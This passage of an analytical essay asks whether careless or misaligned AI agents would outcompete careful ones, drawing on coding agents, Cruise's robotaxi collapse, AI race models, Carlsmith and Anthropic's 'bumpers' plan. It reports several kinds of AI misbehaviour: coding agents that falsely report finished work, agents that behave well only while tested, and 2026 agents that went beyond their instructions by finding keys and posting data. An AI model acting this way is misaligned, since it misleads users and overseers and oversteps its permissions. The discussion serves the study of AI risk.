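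This evidence comes from one heavy user's experience and what others told that user, and nobody has counted how often the behaviour occurs. The researcher gave the agents unusually hard jobs, left them alone for long periods and expects ordinary programming to go better. Opus 4.6 was already an improvement on 4.5. Some people had told the researcher that Codex exaggerated less than Claude, though Codex made the fake video in Luu's story. The researcher doubts that the models were sabotaging anything and thinks they had learned to seek "apparent success". The researcher kept using them, and calls it somewhat ironic that Opus 4.6 helped write the post.

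### Why training may produce agents like this

Redwood Research attributes the behaviour to training that rewarded the agents for work that looked good to a human or automated scorer. If the scorer can't tell a finished job from one that only looks finished, both earn the same reward, and the second takes less effort. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button has a similar weakness.

The Redwood researcher tentatively infers this from how the models behaved. The parts they skipped were usually ones that they were likely to get wrong and that a program couldn't easily check. Opus 4.5 also tended to stop just before it ran out of room for more text, as it might if attempts that ran over had failed in training. The April update to GPT-4o is better documented because OpenAI knew which signals it had added, though it had made several changes at once.

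A careful agent would be at a disadvantage as long as buyers can't check the results. Suppose one agent does 70 percent of a job and admits it, while another does 60 percent and reports that it has finished. A buyer who compares only the reports will choose the worse agent. Still, no known case shows an honest coding agent losing customers to a dishonest one this way. Luu and the Redwood researcher compared agents with doing the work themselves, and found the agents worth using.

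### "AI is Worse Is Better"

In 2025 the essay *AI is Worse Is Better* applied Gabriel's mechanism to AI programming. Critics complained that AI-written code was bloated, insecure and hard to maintain. A 2024 Google report had found that AI was hurting software stability, and another firm had found much more duplicated code. The essay replies that "it doesn't really matter" whether the critics are right. Nearly three-quarters of the 730 software engineers surveyed by Wired already used language models at least once a week. AI does perhaps half of the right thing, so it spreads, and it will improve once people depend on it.

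The essay extends the argument to medicine, law and most other skilled work. A doctor gives better advice than a chatbot, but many people can't reach or afford a doctor, and a chatbot is always available for $20 a month. For those people, the chatbot will often be the least bad option.

This is a good account of why people adopt AI, but it fits only part of Gabriel's theory. His winners were simple inside and ran on cheap machines. A language model is simple to use but very expensive to build, which in Gabriel's terms puts it nearer the MIT style, where a simple interface matters most. The essay also compares AI with human programmers and doctors, so it doesn't address whether a careless AI would beat a careful one. An agent that does "half the right thing" is like early Unix if it tells the user that the job is half done. If it reports the whole job as complete, it is giving the user wrong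 information, and Gabriel later advised never shipping a product that did that.

Whether the critics were right does affect what companies gain from AI. Suppose a firm has to undo 5 of every 100 changes it makes, and AI doubles its output from 100 changes to 200 without altering that rate. The firm now has to find and undo 10 changes instead of 5, and an agent that falsely reports success makes them harder to find.

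Luu's experience suggests that a firm can manage this if it checks the work well. He built a system at his company that turns customers' support requests into proposed fixes. A person reviews every fix, and so far nobody knows of a false positive. Other programmers who tried similar testing methods immediately found bugs, including some in the major web browsers. Yet Luu runs into more bugs in other people's software than he did ten years ago, though AI isn't necessarily the cause.

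A study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, activity per release more than doubled.

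## Cruise and Waymo: a market in which the faster expansion failed

Driverless taxis make their mistakes in public, whereas a coding agent's false report can go unnoticed for months. Cruise and Waymo ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time. Cruise expanded faster there but no longer runs a taxi service anywhere.

### Two fleets in one city

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Cruise started in San Francisco in 2013, and the carmaker General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016. Both companies needed permission from two state agencies. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge passengers for rides.

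| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides open to the public | San Francisco, 2022 | Phoenix area, 2020 |
| Permission to charge for them in San Francisco | June 2022 | August 2023 |
| Cars in San Francisco, August 2023 | Up to 300 at night and 100 by day | About 250 |

At first the CPUC limited Cruise to 30 cars, working at night in part of San Francisco. In August 2023 it let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides anywhere in the city at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars. The city government had asked the commission to set safety requirements first, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). A week after the vote, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the DMV told the company to halve its fleet in the city.

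Cruise was also moving into Phoenix and Austin, and considering Nashville, Japan and Dubai. GM told investors that Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible", though safety would remain "the gating metric".

### The collision of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October, a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise taxi, which hit her about three seconds later. The taxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

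The fullest account comes from a review that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent's engineers thought a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on afterwards. They traced the second movement to a series of errors:

1. The car's software lost track of the woman as she fell. Just before the impact, the laser sensors it relied on to locate a collision could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.
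2. The software therefore recorded a collision at the side of the car, not the front.
3. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a serious frontal collision, but to pull over after a less severe one at the side.
4. The car was already in the outside lane, where it could have stayed. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it moved off to look for a place to stop.

The car stopped again only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

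Clearing the road after a minor bump is reasonable, but the car behaved wrongly in a rare situation that its designers had not handled properly. Nobody had left out a function to save time. Exponent did not examine Cruise's safety work as a whole, so we can't tell whether a slower company would have found the problem first.

Cruise's haste was clearer the next day. Its engineers asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided the data didn't justify removing them, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case".

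By Cruise's count, this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. With only one injury, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. Vogt was therefore right that the accident revealed little about how often such injuries would happen. But the engineers already knew that a car running this software could drag a person, and every car in the fleet ran it.

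### What Cruise told officials

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again, apparently with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise met any officials. But early news reports had left out the Nissan and blamed Cruise for the whole accident, and Cruise's managers were preoccupied with correcting those reports. Well into the afternoon, the company was still telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately". It showed them a video that ended before the dragging.

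Cruise planned to show officials the full 45-second video and wait for their questions. Before meeting the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, a Cruise lawyer called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly". During the meeting the video kept freezing, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon but left the dragging out of its first two written reports. San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the video play properly the same day and immediately asked why the car had moved.

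Accounts of the DMV meeting differ on how much of the video Cruise showed. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended at the car's first stop, and the department learned of the second movement from another agency. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered playing the full video over a bad connection, and a search of the computer couldn't settle the matter. Cruise accepts that nobody pointed out the dragging. In a statement filed by the CPUC (2023), an analyst at the agency also said that Cruise had told her the car "immediately stopped".

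On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits with immediate effect, on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. There was "no set time for a suspension", according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise then paused its driverless cars in every city and recalled all 950 vehicles. Within about a month, by early November, it had written new software that would have kept the car still, but this fix did not save the service.

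Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Its lawyers had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers, but no regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that Cruise and GM were both the firm's clients and that the report left out GM's internal discussions. Later in 2024 Cruise resolved a federal criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's announcement, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more charitable conclusion.

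### Small fines and a large loss

Cruise paid three penalties:

- $112,500 to the CPUC, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information
- $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, as Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, reported
- $500,000 to resolve the criminal charge

The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist (2024). GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, or roughly $3 million a day, so the penalties came to less than an average day's spending. Fines of this size would hardly deter a company that expected to win a large new market.

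Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. Vogt resigned in November 2023, and Cruise dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, reported that GM blamed poor leadership and hoped that admitting it would help get the cars back on the road. In 2024 Cruise resumed driving in Arizona and Texas, with people behind the wheel. That December GM stopped funding the taxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It moved Cruise's technical work to driver-assistance systems for its own cars.

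### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo kept operating in San Francisco and opened its service there to everyone in June 2024. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week across the country. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

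Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. That implies about 185 crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers, or roughly 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

Waymo chose the comparison, so it needs an outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 percent fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The result also seems not to hold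 in Austin, which Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out as an exception. Still, the difference is large enough that a fair amount of error in the data would not erase it.

Despite a good average record, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into places where road crews were working, even after the company had taken corrective steps. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 in one incident. Another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that its cars had hit nothing.

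Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order did not cover. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the areas. This was the second such halt that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. By the end of November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to another Carscoops article, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

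Waymo is therefore careful only in comparison with Cruise. But the DMV let Waymo keep carrying passengers on city streets, whereas it had taken all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

### What stopped Cruise?

Cruise's passengers don't seem to have stopped its expansion. There is no sign that they were leaving before the suspension, and the woman injured under its car was not a customer. Her injury was an externality, and a company can keep growing for a long time while other people bear the harm it causes, as the makers of C programs did.

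Cruise stopped because the DMV could withdraw its permission overnight. If the DMV had lacked that power, Vogt's decision to keep the cars running would have stood for longer. Stopping Cruise also disrupted others fairly little, since its passengers could call another taxi and few other businesses depended on it. No agency could have withdrawn C in the same way. But licensing had not made Cruise expand cautiously. The CPUC had allowed unlimited growth two months earlier, against the city's wishes.

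The DMV would probably have acted less harshly if Cruise had been open about the dragging. NHTSA, which had the full video from the first afternoon, opened an investigation two weeks later but did not order the cars off the road. It doesn't license taxis, though, so its options were different. On 16 October a DMV official was still talking about closing the case before moving on to Cruise's plans for a larger fleet. A week later, a political consultant warned Cruise that the DMV was "pissed" because it did not believe it had seen the full video. The consultant's account is second-hand, and the dragging alone was serious enough to justify a suspension. But the account suggests that the accident led to an indefinite ban because the DMV had lost trust in Cruise.

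It also mattered that Cruise could not blame anyone else for the 20 feet the car travelled after its first stop. The Nissan's driver had caused the accident, and Cruise was right to correct reports that said otherwise, but Cruise had written the software, owned the car and run the service.

Waymo also had a four-year head start, and Alphabet could afford to wait longer for a profit than a carmaker could. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, less than two months before GM gave up on Cruise. GM might have lost patience even without Cruise's accident, since Ford and Volkswagen had closed their own driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without a comparable one.

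Waymo may also have had better technology, but the companies' own figures don't allow a fair comparison. Cruise, too, had claimed fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles.

These advantages help explain why Waymo prospered and why GM didn't pay to rebuild Cruise. They don't explain why Cruise, still trying to expand in mid-October 2023, had no driverless cars on the road by the end of the month. Uber had earlier gone through a similar sequence. One of its test cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, the state suspended its tests, and Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020. These are only two cases, but in both a regulator acted long before the owner gave up.

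### Would the same checks stop an AI agent?

Agents that work inside computers can do visible harm, as when one published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer. But much of the harm they could do would be invisible to bystanders. A customer may never learn that their phone number leaked through an open MCP server, and a programmer may not discover for months that an agent faked a test.

A developer also generally doesn't need a licence to release an agent, though members of Congress have proposed an approval process for the most advanced models. A company that runs an agent on its own computers can still withdraw it quickly, much as OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days of releasing it. Nobody can withdraw OpenClaw that way, because people have copies on their own machines.

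Responsibility is also harder to assign. If an OpenClaw agent sends someone's private files to a stranger, the fault might lie with the company that trained the model, the volunteers who wrote the agent's software, the owner who gave it access, or the stranger who hid an instruction in an email. Each of these parties can blame the others, which Cruise could not do.

Openness depends partly on whether anyone can check what a company tells officials. Cruise had to report its crashes to NHTSA, and the evidence included a video, a trail of blood on the street and a fire crew who had seen the car's final position. Some laws require AI developers to report the most serious incidents, but the records of an agent's work usually belong to the developer or the user, and the agent's own account may be false.

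The checks are stronger where an agent works for a business that already needs a licence, such as a bank or a hospital. A regulator can act against that business no matter who wrote the agent, so the business has a reason to choose a careful agent, as long as somebody notices the harm a careless one causes.

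## Whether the argument carries over to misaligned AI agents

Gabriel's thesis concerns operating systems and programming languages, which have no aims. Anyone who concludes from it that misaligned agents will beat careful ones has to accept some version of these five premises:

1. Developers who take less care release their agents sooner or sell them for less.
2. Those agents are good enough for people to adopt.
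3. Buyers can't see the misalignment, or other people bear most of its cost.
4. Adoption reinforces itself, so an early lead lasts.
5. Repair comes too late, because the agents have already done serious harm or because nobody can remove them.

The premises support three different conclusions, depending on which of them are true:

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
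| Careless agents sell | They are good enough, and the flaw is hidden or falls on others | Nothing |
| Careless agents displace careful ones | The same, plus an earlier or cheaper release and self-reinforcing adoption | Buyers use one agent instead of several |
| Careless agents cause a catastrophe | They are good enough, the flaw is hidden or falls on others, and repair comes too late | The agents can do enormous harm that nobody can undo |

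Careless agents sell. Programmers keep using coding agents that falsely claim to have finished their work, and users in OpenAI's test liked the version of GPT-4o that flattered them. But there is no good evidence that either product took customers from a more careful rival, and no agent has caused a catastrophe.

Careless agents could cause a catastrophe without displacing careful ones, so good sales of careful agents are weak evidence of safety. If 99 out of 100 companies run careful agents, the remaining company's agent could still do terrible damage. Careless agents could also take the whole market and do little harm, if the worst they did was exaggerate how much work they had done.

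### Unreliable agents and misaligned ones

Buyers are fairly good at rejecting unreliable agents, but an agent that works until its aims diverge from theirs looks like the best product on sale. Suppose a company tests two accounting agents on 200 invoices. One gets 5 percent of them wrong, so the company sees about ten errors and rejects it. The other would divert money if it controlled a large enough account, but it processes every invoice in the trial correctly, so the company chooses it.

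An agent can pass a buyer's tests without deceiving anyone. If it misbehaves in one situation in 100,000, a buyer who tests it 1,000 times has a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Once a million people each use it ten times a day, it misbehaves about 100 times a day.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith of the research funder Open Philanthropy, asks why anyone would release an agent that will seek power its developers never meant it to have. He means agents that outperform the best humans at work such as science, business strategy or persuasion, plan ahead, and understand what power would do for them. Power helps with almost any objective, so he expects such an agent to seek it if its objectives are wrong.

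Carlsmith first argues that releasing obviously misaligned agents is bad for business. If developers couldn't stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, they would have trouble selling the robots, so few cats would die. Similarly, the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly. Carlsmith also doesn't expect companies to release obviously useless agents on purpose.

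He worries more about agents that are useful and seem to behave well. Developers may not know that such an agent is misaligned, because their tests can't cover every situation it will face, and because a capable agent may behave well in tests in order to be released. Or they may suspect a problem but release the agent anyway, expecting to contain the problem or make money before it appears. They also bear only part of the risk, since most of the people an agent could harm have no say in its release.

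His best illustration is a thought experiment about chimpanzees. Scientists breed chimps far cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimps don't want to help humans and would take power if it got them more food. Then a pandemic starts, and everyone knows the chimps could design a vaccine, so somebody will use them. Others will use them to win elections or make a billion dollars, and anyone who refuses to use them will lose to the people who do.

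This resembles Gabriel's account of why people adopted Unix, except that Unix users could find out what was missing. The number of developers also matters. If each of ten developers independently has a 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous agent by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The developer who most underestimates the danger is also the most likely to release one. But the developers' chances may not be independent. For example, if alignment turns out to be easy, it may be easy for all of them.

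Carlsmith doesn't think any of this is inevitable. Drug companies also compete to be first, yet regulation, lawsuits and market forces keep their safety standards fairly high. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 percent. He calls these figures subjective and highly unstable, so they are better read as a sign that he took the danger seriously than as measurements of it.

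### A race in which safety costs speed

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that people who abandon safety "may get to ASI [artificial superintelligence] first". In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this competitive pressure.

In the model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

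Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent, and it expects 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut its own safety. A small cut of size x raises a team's chance of winning by about x/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also costs it about x/n, because it wins one time in n and would now be running a greater risk. The two effects balance when

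s = µ / (e × n),

which here is 0.5. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.) The race therefore ends with a 50 percent chance of disaster, and each team expects 0.25, half of what it would have had if both had stayed careful.

The table shows the chance of disaster for other cases, all with µ = 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
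|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity (e) makes the race safer in every case. More teams make it more dangerous here, though this can reverse if each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. Knowing about capabilities also adds danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. A larger µ makes the race safer because teams gain less by cutting corners. With µ = 2 and no information about capabilities, two teams choose complete safety even at e = 1.

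Careless teams don't beat careful ones in this model. When nobody knows anyone's capability, all the teams choose the same level of safety. When each team knows its own, the more capable teams choose more safety, and the most capable team wins, so no team is more careful than the winner. Racing is dangerous because it makes every team less careful, much as ChatGPT's success shortened Google's wait.

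Under the same rules, one team's commitment to complete safety helps much more if the other team believes it. If the other team doesn't know about the commitment and keeps its safety at 0.5, the careful team wins only one time in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50 to 44 percent. If the other team knows about the commitment and believes it, its best choice is to raise its own safety to about 0.82. The careful team then wins a third of the time, which is better for it than racing, and the chance of disaster falls to 12 percent.

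### What later models change

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assumed a disaster hurts every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that the risk falls only on developers who ignore safety, while careful developers are slower and pay an extra cost. That assumption fits Cruise, which lost its business while Waymo kept operating, better than it fits an agent that nobody can control.

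*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies W, the winner's advantage over the loser. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. Racing gives a player a safety level of 0.85, which we can read as a 15 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both players with 0. If two equal players pause, each expects 1 − W/2. If one races instead, it expects at most 0.85, even if racing guarantees victory. Pausing is then better for a selfish player whenever W is below 0.3, so racing looks attractive only to someone who believes that coming second would be much worse than winning.

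The teams in the 2013 model also choose once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When it is intermediate, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would rather stop than risk its future profits.

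A greater danger can therefore make selfish firms more careful, provided they recognise it and each can see what the other is doing. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, one can build up a lead before the other reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. This information makes the 2013 race more dangerous, but it helps here because the firms can use it to respond to each other.

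In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates two reasons for racing. A lab wants the prize for coming first, and it considers only its own share of the danger it creates. In his example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses top human experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power they put into making AI more capable, they take 69 months, and the chance is about 4 percent. Making every racing lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance only to 54 percent.

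Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the labs' eagerness to win until his model reproduced the race in that scenario, so the model can't be used to predict whether labs will race that fast. It is more useful for comparing policies. Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

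In all these models, a developer can make a system safer by taking more time. That is only partly true of misalignment, because nobody yet knows how much time would be enough, and a developer can learn some things only by building a system and testing it.

### Trial and error

Gabriel expected people to adopt a flawed product, find its faults and fix most of them. Anthropic and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disagree about how far AI developers can rely on this process.

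Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* accepts that trial and error works in most technical fields. If it works for alignment too, he says, we will probably survive, so researchers should concentrate on the ways it could fail. AI might improve so suddenly that the first attempt has to be right, or an AI might behave well in order to deceive people. He thinks some less dramatic failures are at least as likely:

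- People hide the problem. A software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, so they write programs that fail without reporting it.
- Nobody knows what to look for. Someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, gets one that works, and never thinks to ask whether it would make a good bomb.
- The harm takes too long to appear. No laboratory test of leaded petrol could have shown what it would do to people over decades.
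- People can't measure what they want. A campaigner can test which message persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but can't test in the same way whether Bob should vote for her.

Wentworth calls training on human feedback, the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT, "uniquely terrible" because he thinks that, like the executive's bonus, it removes the faults people notice and leaves the rest. A GPT-4o update partly supports him, since users' ratings encouraged the model's flattery, though OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Human feedback also made earlier models invent facts less often, so it fixes some real problems while hiding others.

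He considers the objection that organisations have always rewarded people for hiding problems, yet we have survived. He answers that twentieth-century organisations could hardly have wiped out humanity even if they had tried. This is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend on how powerful the agents are. It doesn't show that trial and error fails for the agents people use today.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* bets on trial and error for AI systems that are about as capable as human experts. The name comes from the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. The proposal works like this:

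1. Train the model to be helpful, honest and harmless by the usual methods.
2. Check it for misalignment in several different ways, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If there is a warning sign, look for the cause.
4. Go back to an earlier stage of training, change whatever caused the problem, and train again.
5. Repeat until the warning signs stop, or change plans if they keep coming back.
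6. Release the model gradually, keep monitoring it, and return to the search for causes if new signs appear.

The essay's main hypothesis is that this process will usually produce a model with no warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts, and that such a model will very probably be aligned. It cites Claude 3.7 as an early example. The model cheated on some programming tasks during training, and Anthropic noticed and partly corrected this.

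Much depends on whether the checks fail independently. Suppose there are six, and each catches a misaligned model 70 percent of the time. If they are independent, all six miss it with probability 0.3^6, or about 0.07 percent. If they all fail in the same cases, they miss it 30 percent of the time, the same as a single check.

Repeating the process creates another problem, which Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose the training method never produces an aligned model, and each attempt gives the developer a new misaligned one to test. If every attempt has a probability m of slipping past all the checks, the chance that a misaligned model has passed after k attempts is

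1 − (1 − m)^k.

With six independent checks that each catch 70 percent of misaligned agents, the chance that at least one such agent passes every check is 0.7 percent after ten attempts and 52 percent after a thousand. If each check catches 90 percent, the chance after a thousand attempts is only 0.1 percent. The essay suggests that a developer with excellent checks might safely repeat the process thousands of times, while one with only two or three checks might go wrong after a handful of attempts.

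Wentworth and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to. Wentworth doesn't estimate how likely trial and error is to fail, and Anthropic expects its assumptions to start failing once AI is much better than humans at reasoning. By then it hopes to have trustworthy AI researchers that can help find a better approach. Wentworth and Anthropic differ mainly over less capable systems, and over whether correcting the visible faults makes the rest harder to find. Inspecting a model's internals addresses part of Wentworth's objection, since it doesn't rely only on the model's behaviour.

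Under the bumpers proposal, developers would also make most repairs before release. Gabriel's users found the faults themselves, which was tolerable when the result was a crashed program. Anthropic relies on users' experience only as a backup. Unlike Gabriel's approach, its plan therefore needs a developer willing to delay a product that already looks ready. The essay concedes that if aligning a model proves slow and expensive, the plan works only if competition and regulation allow developers enough time.

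Carlsmith expects early failures to provide some warning, but gives three reasons it may not be enough. Developers may correct the behaviour without changing the objective behind it, for instance by teaching an agent to tell only lies that nobody will detect. A more capable agent may cause fewer visible incidents because it is better at predicting when people will catch it. And some developers may understand the danger and go ahead anyway. He also notes that a frightening failure can produce a strong reaction, as when nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps more than they should have.

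### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited that decision when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to the center's newsletter, it gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

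*Putting up Bumpers* contains similar reasoning, though it was not written to defend that decision. It says that how many risks a developer should investigate, and how deeply, depends partly on whether others are "already taking much greater risks". Gan's result gives Anthropic some support, since a pause by one developer would do less than a rule shared by all. But in the two-team race, a careful team influences its rival by making a commitment the rival believes. Anthropic gave up the chance to do this, and its critics are right to count that as a loss.

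In April Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a leap in hacking ability, so it gave the model only to selected organisations to let them secure their own software first. In June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but wasn't sure that the model was much better in practice at finding them.

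Anthropic accepted a delay of about two months for general customers, mainly to protect people who had not bought the product. This counts against a simple version of the argument in which companies ignore any harm to others. But Anthropic was worried about people misusing the model, which is a different problem from misalignment. Misuse is easier to plan for, because a developer can demonstrate that a model can break into a computer. It is much harder to demonstrate that a model would do so against its user's wishes in a situation that has not come up.

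OpenAI had to deal with agents that had gone beyond their instructions. In July, it stopped some work after a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for its results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the text in August. By then OpenAI also suspected that a coming model, Astra, had reached the level of hacking ability that it classes as critical. It confirmed this in September in *Path to Astra*.

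In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had misbehaved over the summer while searching federal websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that some agents found developers' keys for Department of Education data, though they obtained only public information. Others took public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

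OpenAI paused training again in late September after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. OpenAI has also let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

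These events support the premise that care takes time and money. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A less careful company could save that computing power. But OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so for now a careless rival doesn't gain a price advantage by skipping it.

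There is no sign yet that OpenAI lost customers because of the pauses. On 29 September, in the middle of the second pause, it announced that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. But the pauses are a weak test, because both were short and affected models that customers didn't have. A company that withdrew a popular agent for six months would take a much greater risk.

The repairs were quick, but many restrict what an agent can reach or help people stop it. They don't necessarily change what it tries to do, which was Carlsmith's concern about superficial fixes. OpenAI says it is also training models to be more honest about their actions and less likely to exploit mistakes in how it scores them. We can't tell from a few quiet months whether that has worked. The research model also got onto the internet after OpenAI began tightening its controls in the summer, so the first round of repairs was incomplete.

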